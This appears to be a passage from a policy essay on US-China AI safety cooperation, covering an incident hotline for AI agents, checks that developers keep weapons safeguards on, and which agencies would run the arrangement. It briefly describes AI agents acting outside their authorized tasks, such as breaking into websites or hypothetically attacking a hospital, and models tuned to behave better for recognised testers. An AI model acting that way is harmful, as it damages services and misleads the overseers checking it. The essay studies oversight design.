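Industry analyst Paul Triolo suggested to VOA that a likely trigger for a notice would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other online systems in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA he expects the two sides to concentrate on incidents that injure people or do serious economic damage, such as an AI system accidentally attacking a hospital and forcing it to close. Triolo's trigger is easier to judge but would produce many notices about minor incidents, while Chan's might produce a notice only after people had been hurt.

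A compromise would require urgent notice when an agent run from one country acts outside its authorized task and disrupts, or could soon disrupt, a government system or essential service in the other country. The table applies both Triolo's trigger and the compromise.

| Case | Unauthorized access in either country | Danger to an essential service or government system in the other country |
|---|---|---|
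| Hugging Face | Notice | No notice, unless the agents had altered files that Chinese services use |
| Australian Medicare portal | No notice | No notice; Washington should tell Australia directly |
| Tencent-linked agents | Doubtful, since the main safeguards held | No notice; the operator and the map service are both Chinese |
| Accidental attack on a hospital in the other country | Notice | Notice at once |

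Under the compromise, none of the three real cases would have led to an urgent notice. That is reasonable, because something as minor as zoo entrances doesn't justify urgent contact with Beijing. But staff who go years without using a channel won't know how to use it in a crisis. The governments could also exchange less serious cases every quarter, such as the Hugging Face and Tencent incidents, without naming the companies.

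The most important case for the channel to handle is the hospital attack. Christopher LaRoche, quoted by The Straits Times, points out that if agents got into sensitive infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that a deliberate attack was not under way. Stopping the agent at a time announced in advance would be more convincing than a verbal assurance. If Chinese officials say the operator will cut off the agent at two o'clock, and the attack on the hospital ends then, American officials have some evidence that the notice is genuine. A country whose operators can't stop their agents could not offer this evidence, so the channel depends on the first of the four requirements.

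#### A user who obtained serious help with a weapon

Suppose an American developer discovers that a user in a third country spent three weeks getting its model to help with a biological weapon, and that the answers broke the draft rule. The trigger for agents would not cover this case, because no agent acted outside its task. The channel needs a separate trigger for cases where someone who works for neither government has obtained operational assistance with a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon and may be trying to use that assistance.

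The notice would give the type of weapon, the region where the user seems to be, whether police have found the person, and whether other models might have the same weakness. It would leave out the conversation and how the user got past the safeguards. Chinese developers could then retest their models on that type of request without learning anything that would help an attacker.

Police might want to delay the notice so that the suspect doesn't hear about it. A delay of a day or two seems acceptable if no attack is near. A harder problem arises if the user works for the government that would receive the notice. Anthropic found links to a military research institute in one of the biology cases it blocked, and a notice about such a case would amount to an accusation. Governments should raise those cases through ordinary diplomacy, as questions about compliance with the weapons treaties.

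If the model was open-weight, its developer would not have seen the conversation, so the warning would have to come from the police, a DNA supplier or a hospital with an unusual patient. They would need to know whom to tell.

### Who reports, how soon and what follows

A government can only share incidents it knows about. Triolo says both countries would first need to require major AI companies to report serious incidents at home. California's SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger, and New York's RAISE Act gives them 72 hours. These reports go to state officials, so a developer could obey both laws without telling the federal government. China's rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, give most network operators four hours and operators of critical infrastructure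 one hour.

A possible schedule for urgent cases would be:

| Step | Who acts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Report at home | The operator, or the developer or victim if they notice first | 4 hours after having good reason to suspect an incident |
| First notice | The operator's government | 2 hours after the report |
| Reply | The duty officer on the other side | 1 hour |
| Update on whether the agent has stopped | The operator's government | Every 12 hours until it has |
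| Written account of the cause and the repair | The operator's government | 30 days |

The deadline for the first report should start when a company suspects an incident, because confirming one can take far too long. In the Hugging Face incident, even a one-hour deadline for OpenAI would have achieved nothing until OpenAI suspected its own agents. Hugging Face knew about the incident at least four days before that. If it had reported to a federal office, officials could have asked every large American developer to check its agents.

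The first notice should be a short form that gives the time, the kind of system affected, whether the agent has stopped, and a technical contact. The sender would withhold model weights, users' names, weapons details and any unfixed security holes. Without a fixed form, officials in both capitals would spend hours approving the wording.

Triolo expects the channel to need dedicated technical staff who are on duty day and night, speak both languages, and have authority to reply without asking a minister. Melanie Sisson of Brookings wants both leaders to hear quickly about incidents that affect nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure.

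After the emergency, the operator would hand its records to investigators in its own country, who would try to reproduce the failure. They would have a good chance of succeeding, because in the study of harmful sessions only 14 were rare slips, in which the same model caused harm in fewer than three of five repeats. The written account could then cover whether the fault lay in the instructions, the information available to the agent or the model itself, and what the operator had changed.

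### How earlier hotlines failed

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972, after years of dangerous maneuvers and several collisions between their ships. It forbade acts such as aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships in mock attacks, and gave captains signals to use. The navies exchanged information about incidents through their attachés and met every year to review them. The meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

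The American and Chinese armed forces have had a maritime consultation agreement since 1998 and a defense telephone link since 2008, but neither has worked reliably in a crisis. On 4 February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon immediately asked for a call between Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and his counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China did not take the call, and its defense ministry later said the United States had not created the right atmosphere. China had cancelled several military dialogues in August 2022 over House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan.

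The phone lines between Washington and Beijing worked in 2023, but Beijing treated answering as a concession that Washington had to earn. An AI channel could easily fail the same way, particularly because the AI dialogue is part of trade talks that a dispute over chips could interrupt. The agreement should therefore say that neither side may suspend the channel during a dispute, and that a reply confirms only that a message was received. An Incidents at Sea approach would add monthly test calls and a yearly review by the engineers who handle the cases. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) similarly argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking.

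None of this would force Beijing to answer, but a duty officer who replies to monthly tests could probably acknowledge a real notice without asking for political permission, which a defense minister could not have done in 2023.

### Exposing weaknesses and covering up attacks

Companies have reasons to withhold information about their models. Chinese laboratories are "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation", Chan says in Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026), and DIGITIMES reports that models seen as risky have trouble winning acceptance from Chinese regulators and investors. Secrecy can also hide work on safety. Fangcun's chief executive, Xiaojian Li, says DeepSeek has put much more effort into safety without announcing it.

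CAICT, a Chinese state research institute, has tested Chinese models and identified high risks, but it publishes most of the results without naming the models, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Incident notices could leave out company names in the same way. Each country could also promise lower fines to operators that report promptly, provided they still have to pay for the damage.

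Governments worry more about infrastructure. China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September that advanced American models could pose serious risks to China's critical systems, so Beijing won't want to tell Washington which of those systems an agent has damaged. The proposed notice avoids most of this difficulty because the country that runs the agent sends it and the affected country only has to acknowledge it. The sender still reveals that its operator lost control of the agent. Triolo thinks the channel's durability will depend on how well both sides protect sensitive information.

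The opposite fear is that a government could attack and then blame a runaway agent. An example with invented numbers shows when a notice would still be worth believing. Suppose the victim initially thinks there is a 30 percent chance that an attack is deliberate. Governments send notices for 90 percent of real accidents, and attackers send false ones 20 percent of the time. After a notice, the probability of a deliberate attack falls to

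(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 9 percent.

If attackers sent false notices 90 percent of the time, the probability would stay at 30 percent and the notice would provide no information. Requiring the sender to stop the agent makes a false notice less attractive, because the attacker has to give up the attack. The requirement offers little protection when the attack has already done its damage, such as by stealing data, so a notice should never excuse the government that sends it.

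Silence would also become more alarming: with the original numbers, the probability of a deliberate attack rises to 77 percent if no notice comes. But OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents with the attack on Hugging Face, and a Chinese operator could be just as slow. The victim's government should therefore be able to ask first whether anyone on the other side has lost control of an agent, and should give the other government time to check before treating silence as evidence of an attack.

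## Checking that the other side complies

A government that accepts the sample clause will want evidence that the other country's developers are following it. According to CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, the UN's Scientific Advisory Board counts three things as AI verification: confirming independently how a system was trained, what it can do, and whether its safety tests were done properly. For a rule on weapons answers, each government would have to check four claims:

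- The developer ran the agreed tests and reported the true results.
- The model now in service is the one that passed.
- Its safeguards are still on.
- There is no undeclared model that should have been tested.

A developer that wants to cheat will falsify whichever claim is hardest to check. If inspectors would catch 90 percent of false test reports but only 10 percent of undeclared models, the developer will hide a model, and the system will be only about 10 percent effective. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument and proposes six independent layers of checks. Three use hardware: security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, and sensors that measure activity such as power use. The others are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

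The layers are designed for projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months. A rule on what models may answer also requires checks on much smaller actions, such as switching off a filter. Some of the most useful methods are simpler than any on the list.

| Method | Claims it helps to check | What the inspected side reveals | Works today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying access and asking questions | Test results, safeguards | Almost nothing | Yes |
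| Inspecting published weights | Test results | Nothing that isn't already public | Yes |
| Fingerprints of model files | Same model | Nothing | Yes for downloads, partly for hosted models |
| Tests in a sealed computing environment | Test results | A pass or a fail, if the seal holds | In pilots |
| Cryptographic proofs | Same model | Nothing, in principle | Not for frontier models |
| Records of chips and training runs | No undeclared model | The size and use of data centers | Partly |
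| Whistle-blowers and intelligence | All four | Whatever the source knows | Yes, but unpredictably |

### Testing from outside

The cheapest check is to open ordinary customer accounts and ask questions that the models are supposed to refuse. At an assumed five cents an answer, running the 3,768 questions needed for six separate tests would cost less than $200, far less than writing them. Lee and Hedlin's *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* puts CAISI's annual budget at $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. It also cites a count of 59 notable models that American developers released last year. If CAISI spent its whole budget testing those models, it would have about $250,000 for each and nothing left for Chinese models.

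Baker and colleagues warn that a dishonest company might recognise testers by their prompts or internet addresses and have the model behave better for them. It could also keep strict safeguards for foreign customers and relax them at home. Testers therefore need accounts inside the other country that look like everyone else's. American testers could get these accounts fairly easily for Chinese services, but Chinese testers would have more trouble because the leading American companies officially don't serve China. An agreement would have to let each side choose people in the other country to hold accounts on its behalf, without telling the developers who they are.

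Passing a test in March is weak evidence that a model would pass in June, since a developer can loosen a filter in an afternoon, perhaps only because customers complained about refusals. Repeating part of the test on random dates is the best available check that safeguards stay on. If the model fails, outsiders can't tell whether someone removed the safeguards or they were never good enough. Baker and colleagues note that a government may want to know which it was, and a fair penalty would depend on the answer.

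If a model's weights are published, the first claim is the easiest of the four to check, because the other government's inspectors can run the model on their own computers and repeat the test.

#### Fingerprints

A digital fingerprint, the same kind of short code that could protect the question banks, can link a test to a particular file. The developer publishes the code for the file that passed. Anyone who downloads the model can recompute the code in a few minutes, and if it matches, the two files are almost certainly identical.

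For a hosted model, the fingerprint proves only that the company has the approved file. The company could still use a different file to answer customers. The fingerprint also doesn't cover filters that run separately from the model. And since changing a single weight changes the fingerprint completely, it can't show whether an update made a harmless repair or removed every refusal. The rule would have to specify which updates need a new test, or developers would either retest every week or stop fixing problems.

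Testers can partly check whether the public service runs the approved model by sending the same few hundred questions to the service and to the approved file, then testing whether the answers differ by more than chance. This should reveal if the model has been replaced with a different one. It could easily miss a version retrained on one narrow subject, which is the change that matters most here, unless some of the questions cover that subject.

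### Sealed tests

Testing a closed model more thoroughly, with its filters off, means either giving foreign inspectors the weights or giving the developer the inspectors' secret questions. *Confidential computing*, a hardware feature, could avoid both. Both sides first read the code of the program that will run the test. The developer then supplies its model in encrypted form, and the inspectors do the same with their questions. The chips decrypt the model and the questions only for that program, which releases a result with a digital signature showing where it came from. If the result is only "pass" or "fail", neither side can use it to copy much of what the other supplied.

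Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined. They also report that Nvidia, Google and Huawei have built or announced versions of the feature, so both countries have suppliers. But they expect current versions to be hackable, and each government would distrust chips from the other's suppliers. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a study from the University of Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative, adds that nobody can check the whole structure of a finished leading-edge chip without destroying it.

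The proposed solution is a neutral data center that the two governments build and guard together. While a company's own data center runs a model, its hardware produces fingerprints of the model, the code and the data. The company later brings the originals to the neutral site, where matching fingerprints prove that they are the ones it used. The other side runs its secret tests there, and only the results leave. The fingerprints show that the tested model is the one in service, which a one-off sealed test doesn't do.

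Harack and colleagues judge that rules on what data centers compute are not verifiable today, but would be after five years of serious effort. They think special network devices might take only several months to design and install, whereas new security features in chips would take years to reach a meaningful share of the world's computing power. Harack and colleagues want this technology to exist, and their estimates depend on political will that neither government has shown. Testing whether a model helps with making weapons is a much smaller job than monitoring every data center. A few racks of jointly inspected chips could run a frontier model on several thousand test questions.

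#### What rivals can safely build together

Joint work on sealed tests carries risks. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues point out in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) that inspectors in a data center could learn about its security systems, and that a partner could hide a backdoor in the shared software and use it to fake compliance. They suggest developing the software openly and paying outsiders to find flaws. They consider research on verification and shared protocols less risky than joint testing of models, partly because tests for CBRN abilities can expose national security information.

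One precedent is the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. A test program that reports only a pass or a fail applies the same idea to software. Another precedent is the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists each measured a nuclear explosion at the other side's test site. This helped the two governments agree on how to check limits on such explosions. An AI version could start with an old open-weight model and harmless chemistry questions. If the sealed test gave the right result and leaked nothing, both sides would have some reason to try it on a model that mattered.

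#### Cryptographic proofs

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets one party prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. A company could use one to prove that an answer came from the model with the published fingerprint, while keeping the model secret. Unlike confidential computing, the proof doesn't require the other side to trust the company's chips.

Producing such a proof takes vastly more computing than producing the answer, so no company could attach one to every reply from a frontier chatbot. Spot checks on a few random answers may become practical sooner. Even a perfect proof would show only which model answered, not whether the answer gave dangerous help with making weapons. Bucknall and colleagues also consider *formal verification* (proving mathematically that a system meets a specification) badly underdeveloped for language models, so for now proofs can support testing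 but not replace it.

### Chips, training runs and network traffic

Most proposals for checking AI agreements start with chips because chips are physical objects that inspectors can count. Training the largest models takes tens of thousands of chips. A register of chips, combined with records of power use and training runs, could help reveal a large secret project. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes the usual approach. An agreement sets a threshold of computing power above which a violation becomes possible, and inspectors account for everything above that threshold.

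An answer about a weapon needs almost no computing power. By a common rule of thumb, a model performs two operations per active parameter for each word fragment it generates. A model with 100 billion active parameters would use about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations for an answer of 2,000 fragments. The training threshold in California's law equals the computing needed for 250 billion such answers, so no inspector could find one forbidden answer by looking at total computing use.

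Counting chips reveals even less about whether safeguards are on. A model that refuses and a copy with its refusals removed can run on the same chips and draw nearly the same power. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares AI verification with the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate. The comparison works better for chips than for models. Diverted uranium shows up as a shortfall in the accounts, but someone can copy a model without removing the original.

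Chip records are still useful for the fourth claim because they could reveal that a developer had trained a large undeclared model. They would miss smaller projects. Harack and colleagues note that making a large model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, whereas modifying an existing open one can cost thousands. The chip-tracking proposal above also excludes consumer graphics cards.

Network records are better suited to checking a rule about what models may answer. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording evidence at the link between a data center and the outside world, without inspecting each chip. Every answer to an outside customer has to cross that link. In principle, inspectors could later choose a recorded exchange and check that the declared model had produced it. The recordings would also cover private conversations, so inspectors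 should hold only fingerprints of the exchanges and ask to see the text of a small sample inside a sealed environment. The method doesn't cover computers that a country hasn't declared.

### Whistle-blowers and intelligence

People can notice things that no device records, such as a manager telling engineers to loosen a filter for an important customer. Baker and colleagues consider whistle-blower programs simple and ready to use. How well these programs work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

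Whistle-blowers are a good check for hidden models but a poor one for moderation, because fewer people are likely to know that a safeguard has been switched off. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who knows about a violation has a 2 percent chance of reporting it within a year. If 200 people know, as they might in a secret training project, the chance of at least one report is about 98 percent. If only five engineers know about a disabled safeguard, the chance is about 10 percent.

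A Chinese engineer who contacted American officials would also risk prosecution for espionage, and an American engineer who contacted Beijing might face a similar risk. Engineers should instead report to an office in their own country, and that government should be required to tell the other side if the rule has been broken. The weakness is that a government could ignore the report to protect its own company.

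Intelligence agencies can intercept messages, recruit sources and watch for new data centers without the other country's permission, and both countries will do so whether or not the agreement mentions it. But a government that reveals what it knows may lose the source, and others have little way to judge whether it is telling the truth. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 possible ways to check limits on research, including search warrants, reviews of training code, whistle-blowers and intelligence. He cautions that some aren't ready and that others may turn out to be undesirable. Some of these methods, such as search warrants, work only if the country under suspicion wants to find the violation.

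### Public services and secret models

The rule in the sample clause is much easier to check than most AI agreements because it concerns help to strangers, and a company can't easily offer a chatbot to the public while hiding it from inspectors. For public services, the fourth claim therefore narrows from "no undeclared model exists" to "nobody is selling or publishing an untested model". Inspectors can check most of that by watching app stores, download sites and services that resell access, but they would miss a model sold privately to a few customers.

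Monitoring a rule on answers also costs far less than watching every data center. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a different kind of deal, a pause in frontier AI development. In that model, two rivals can sustain the pause only while the monitoring needed to deter a secret breakout costs no more than either side gains from cooperating. As computing power grows, a cheater can reach the frozen frontier sooner, leaving the other side less time to respond. A rule on answers avoids that problem because it doesn't freeze anyone's research.

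Internal models are harder to check. Developers' own staff often use versions with fewer safeguards, and an outside tester can't buy access to them. Under a rule against helping strangers make weapons, the main danger is that someone steals such a version or an employee misuses it. Whistle-blowers and company records of who used the model would help investigators, but both depend largely on the company's cooperation.

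Military models are even harder to check, which is another reason to exempt them. After Shenzhen, Bessent said that competition between the two countries would not affect their agreement on human involvement in military decisions, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. The report mentions no way to check compliance, and evidence that an officer had approved a strike would be in some of the most secret systems either country owns. Harack and colleagues rate the prospects for verifying rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and still "limited" after five years' work.

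### How many models to inspect

Even public models may be too numerous for inspectors to test them all. Suppose developers have released 200 models covered by the rule, of which 4 break it, and inspectors choose 40 at random. The chance that all four violators stay out of the sample is

160/200 × 159/199 × 158/198 × 157/197 = 0.41,

so with a perfect test, the inspectors have a 59 percent chance of catching at least one. If the test catches only 80 percent of the violators it examines, each violator has a 16 percent chance of being both chosen and caught. The chance of catching at least one of the four falls to about 50 percent.

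The table compares ways of raising it.

| Inspection plan | Share of examined violators the test catches | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 40 of 200 at random | 80% | 50% |
| 40 of 200 at random, with a better test | 95% | 57% |
| 80 of 200 at random | 80% | 79% |
| 40 of the 80 most capable, if all four violators are among them | 80% | 87% |
| 40 of 200 at random, with a new sample in each of three years | 80% | 88% |
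| All 200 | 80% | 99.8% |

Improving the test helps little, because most violating models that escape detection were never in the sample. Choosing more carefully which models to test helps most for the effort involved, and inspectors can do this by using a cheap knowledge test to pick out the most capable ones. The three-year plan takes longer and assumes that the same four models stay in service and that the test doesn't miss the same ones every time.

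Random sampling works much less well if only one model breaks the rule. A random sample of 40 would catch it just 16 percent of the time, and a developer that cared only about money would cheat unless it expected the penalty for getting caught to be more than six times its gain. An attacker may also need only one lax model. Inspectors should therefore test every model near the frontier and use random samples for the rest.

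If the test also wrongly fails 2 percent of compliant models, a sample of 40 has a 55 percent chance of producing at least one false accusation. Requiring a second, independent failure before anyone complains reduces that chance to under 2 percent, but it also lowers the chance of catching one of the four real violators from 50 to 42 percent. That is probably a good trade between two governments that already accuse each other of spying. Baker and colleagues suggest responding to doubtful results by first asking for an explanation, then investigating further, and only then demanding more intrusive checks or imposing a partial penalty.

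Inspections can support cooperation without being close to perfect. In the assurance game described earlier, a government needed to be more than 60 percent confident that the other side was using safeguards. Suppose it starts at 50 percent and expects a cheating country to have four violators. A clean result from the basic plan would raise its confidence to 67 percent, which is enough. If it expects a cheating country to hide just one violator, a clean result would raise its confidence to only 54 percent, which is too low.

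### What the weapons treaties achieved

*With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* (Prior, 2026) notes that the Biological Weapons Convention has 189 parties but no independent body to inspect them. The Soviet Union joined the convention in 1975 and then built an enormous secret weapons program. Western governments learned the program's scale from Vladimir Pasechnik, a Soviet scientist who defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the program had existed.

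Negotiators began work in 1995 on a protocol that would have added declarations and visits to laboratories and factories to the Biological Weapons Convention. In June 1998, President Bill Clinton and President Jiang Zemin issued a joint statement in Beijing supporting a protocol with practical measures against violations, as long as it protected business secrets and legitimate security needs. In July 2001, the United States rejected the draft, and the negotiations collapsed. American officials said the protocol would not catch cheats and would put biodefense work and companies' secrets at risk.

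Both objections could return in talks on AI. The same laboratory can make a vaccine or a weapon, and the same model can help with either, so an inspector may see nothing wrong. AI companies also have secrets to protect. But an output rule has an advantage over the 2001 draft, because inspectors can test a public model without entering the company's building. Talks could still fail as they did after the joint statement of 1998, when the two presidents endorsed verification in general but their governments did not agree on a text.

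The Chemical Weapons Convention does have inspectors, who work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague, which began work in 1997. They visit civilian chemical plants, and by 2023 they had verified that members had destroyed all their declared weapons, more than 70,000 tonnes. Undeclared weapons proved much harder to check for. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up its declared stocks, but inspectors found gaps in the declaration, and the organization's investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had carried out further chemical attacks.

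Any party to the chemical convention can also demand a *challenge inspection* of a suspicious site at short notice. None did in the treaty's first 25 years, presumably because a demand would have amounted to a public accusation, but routine visits continued throughout. An AI agreement should likewise rely on routine tests of randomly chosen models, so that no one is accused when a model is chosen.

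In September 2025, Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would pioneer an AI-based system to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, according to Malone News' *The Invisible Inspectors*. This promise falls far short of agreed inspections, but it weakens any American argument that checking biological risks is hopeless, and it gives Beijing an opening to ask for similar checks on American AI models.

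### Whether an unchecked promise has any value

The two governments may sign a statement with no checks on compliance. According to War on the Rocks, the dialogue and incident channel they agreed to in September have no verification or enforcement. It treats them as confidence-building measures, meaning voluntary steps to reduce secrecy and the risk of accidental conflict. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, calls proposals for an international agreement on this subject "disconnected from reality".

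Sceptics have good evidence about governments, most obviously the Soviet program. Harack and colleagues likewise think an agreement is unlikely to change a state's behavior much if nobody can detect a breach. There is also some evidence about companies. Baker and colleagues list cases in which leading AI developers fell short of promises to invest in safety or rushed products to market. A developer that saw a rival gaining customers by relaxing its filters would be tempted to do the same, and a vague joint statement wouldn't stop it.

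Companies can have reasons to follow a norm that no foreign inspector enforces. Customers may ask about it, employees may object to breaking it, and companies have their own governments to satisfy. Tencent and Moonshot cut their models' hacking abilities while China's export rules were still a draft. However, both companies knew that Beijing could punish them, so their behavior is better evidence that domestic regulators can influence companies than that international promises can.

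Each country could enforce a joint rule through its own regulations, without foreign inspectors. If an American developer wrote the rule into the safety framework that California requires it to follow, the state could punish the developer for breaking it, which Beijing would have no means of doing. China's regulators could add the same rule to the tests that companies must pass before they offer a chatbot to the public.

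The sceptics' argument is also weaker for public chatbots than for laboratories or armies. Once the rule is public and precise, universities, journalists and rival companies can test a chatbot and publish its refusal rate, even without government inspections. They could not test a statement as vague as "minimum guardrails". They would need to keep dangerous answers private, and some of their tests would be poor. Even so, a company that broke the rule could expect someone to notice, while the managers of the Soviet weapons program could reasonably hope that no one would.

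## Which bodies would run the arrangement, and in what order

Under a common rule, someone has to write the test questions, order a developer to fix a model that fails, and answer when the other government asks what went wrong. In both countries these jobs fall to different offices. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, which came out before the September agreements, calls this the "expertise-authority gap". The people who know how to test a frontier model are usually not the ones with power over developers, such as the power to stop a release. The paper concluded that neither country had a body clearly in charge of judging frontier risk.

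### Who does what in Washington and Beijing

| Body | Power over developers | Access to models |
|---|---|---|
| US Treasury | Sanctions, but no say over releases | None of its own |
| CAISI | None; it makes recommendations | Voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI |
| National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Energy Department | None | Classified tests of Anthropic's models since April 2024 |
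| He Lifeng's office | None directly; he oversees finance and trade talks | None of its own |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Clears public chatbots and requires security assessments | Through the filing process |
| Industry ministry | Industrial policy and technical standards | Through affiliated institutes |
| Science ministry | Research funding and a share in drafting export controls | No regular testing role |
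| China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) | None | None; some of its members test models |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | None | Runs its own tests of frontier models |

The Treasury leads for the United States because the dialogue grew out of trade talks that Bessent was already running. The department doesn't usually handle AI, and Asia Society expects Bessent's small staff to be stretched. CAISI has the most testing expertise in the government, but its $15 million budget would pay for only 60 people at $250,000 each, with nothing left for computing.

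CAISI is also vulnerable to political pressure. In April 2026, the White House pushed out the center's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days into the job. In June, officials reportedly told the center to stop publishing its evaluations while they carried out Trump's executive order. In July, it published its assessment of Kimi K3 with the British institute, so the pause was short or incomplete.

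The NNSA seems like the natural American partner for the nuclear part of a weapons rule. It tests Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a Top Secret environment, and has built a filter for nuclear questions with the company. Its experience is less relevant to biology, which is the most urgent subject for the rule.

The Commerce Department's export control arm is the only American office that has forced a frontier model off the market, which it did in June by restricting foreign access to Anthropic's models. CAISI, which has the technical expertise, belongs to the same department. Congress could therefore combine that expertise with the export control arm's authority without creating a new agency.

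In China, the Cyberspace Administration has the most power over developers. Its director, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Communist Party's propaganda department, which helps explain why the agency's tests concentrate on political content. CnAISDA, often treated as CAISI's counterpart, is a network of institutions and does no testing itself. Among its members, Shanghai AI Laboratory is the best candidate for joint work. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence would be an awkward choice because it is on an American trade blacklist.

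#### What has changed since July

The two governments have at least named leaders, Bessent and He. A Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*, named Ding Xuexiang, who coordinates China's technology policy, as another possible leader of the Chinese side. Ding has more authority over AI than He, who has a working relationship with Bessent.

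In October, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a White House "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo. Clayton could settle disputes between agencies if Trump backs him. He would still need legal authority to make a developer hand over a model, which the June order does not provide. China's draft export controls would let officials refuse a licence for a model's weights, but they would first have to find someone to test the model. The gap that Asia Society described therefore remains, although each country now has a more obvious person to close it.

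The trade talks offer a useful model. In September, according to China's commerce ministry, the two governments also agreed to set up a working group on agriculture. They chose the American trade representative's office and China's commerce ministry to lead it, invited regulators from both countries, and set a deadline of the end of 2026 for its first meeting. The group has already met for two days in Beijing, according to UA.News' *China and US hold first agricultural trade talks*. The AI dialogue has leaders and a promised date, but the governments have not named any technical agencies to take part.

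The US-China AI dialogue may have held its second round by now. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report in Taiwan's United Daily News, said both sides had confirmed a session for 27 November. If it took place, the Shenzhen summit did not replace the promised round. Neither government appears to have published any results.

### Four ways to organize the work

#### A technical group

MacCarthy and Schonander propose regular expert meetings backed by senior officials. These meetings would need no new law and could start immediately. They would be a good place to carry out Bessent's plan to exchange testing methods.

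The 2024 Geneva talks show how such a group could go wrong. MacCarthy and Schonander blame the mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese diplomats, while Asia Society thinks both delegations lacked people with the skills and authority to deal with frontier models. On either account, at least one delegation lacked professional model testers, so the disagreement matters little for a new group.

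A technical group also can't bind any developer, and its members may lose their jobs when governments change. *Unofficial dialogues*, in which scholars and former officials meet without speaking for their governments, can provide some continuity. Scientists in one such dialogue met in Britain in 2023, wrote the Beijing red lines in 2024, and met again in Venice later that year. The series is still going. Concordia AI, which helped write the Chinese framework of red and yellow lines, is the most active link between the two countries' safety researchers. These people can draft definitions and stay in contact when officials stop talking, but they can't promise that a government will adopt anything. Asia Society reports that American officials, including CAISI's, have so far made little serious effort to engage with the Chinese researchers.

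#### Matching national rules

The parallel action that Sheehan proposes doesn't require a binding agreement, though one would be a bonus. Its great advantage is durability, because developers in each country would still have to obey that country's rules if the dialogue collapsed. As a rough guide to which methods are worth sharing with a rival, Sheehan would probably share one that made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable.

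The United States has no federal rule to match a Chinese one, but a state could go first. California senator Jerry McNerney told Yuyuan Tantian, for the Chinese state media commentary *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, that federal cooperation might be slow and that California could build trust and a framework for others to copy. The US Constitution bars states from making treaties, but California could still write a weapons test that resembles a Chinese one. Illinois will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028, which would give such a test some force.

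#### An agreement among companies

The Trump administration's idea that laboratories in both countries should "police themselves" has some practical appeal. Developers know their own models best and can change a filter without waiting for a legislature. They can also share methods through the Frontier Model Forum, as the NNSA and Anthropic are doing with the design of their nuclear filter. However, the Forum's founders are all American, and Chinese developers would need to join it or have a similar body.

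The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) calls self-policing insufficient after the summer's incidents with AI agents. It also describes a post from before the September talks in which the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV demanded outside audits of American companies. Beijing is therefore unlikely to accept an American developer's word, and Washington has no better reason to accept a Chinese developer's. Company promises could help the two governments prepare a rule but would be a poor substitute for one.

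#### A multilateral body

Beijing prefers the United Nations and the World AI Cooperation Organization, which it launched in Shanghai in July. A body with many members could cover models from third countries, which a bilateral rule leaves out. It would also give poorer countries a say.

Trump's opposition to "globalist regulation" rules out American membership in any body that could restrict developers. The UN's scientific panel on AI and its annual dialogue only advise and discuss, so he might tolerate them more easily, but they could not run tests. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, founded in November 2024, has members that run tests, but China does not belong to it. MacCarthy and Schonander propose letting the bilateral talks grow into a similar network over time, without regulatory powers, and keeping them separate from China's new organization.

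The best combination for a weapons rule is probably matching national rules and a technical group to check that they match. Other countries could adopt the test later.

### What nuclear security cooperation suggests

The United States has faced the problem of teaching a rival about safety before. A *permissive action link* is a lock that keeps anyone without the right code from firing a nuclear weapon. In 1962, the Kennedy administration publicly described the general idea, hoping that the Soviet Union would copy it. In the 1990s, however, the United States withheld help with such locks from China. The details are harder to share than the general idea because engineers can't easily explain how to build a lock into a warhead without discussing the warhead.

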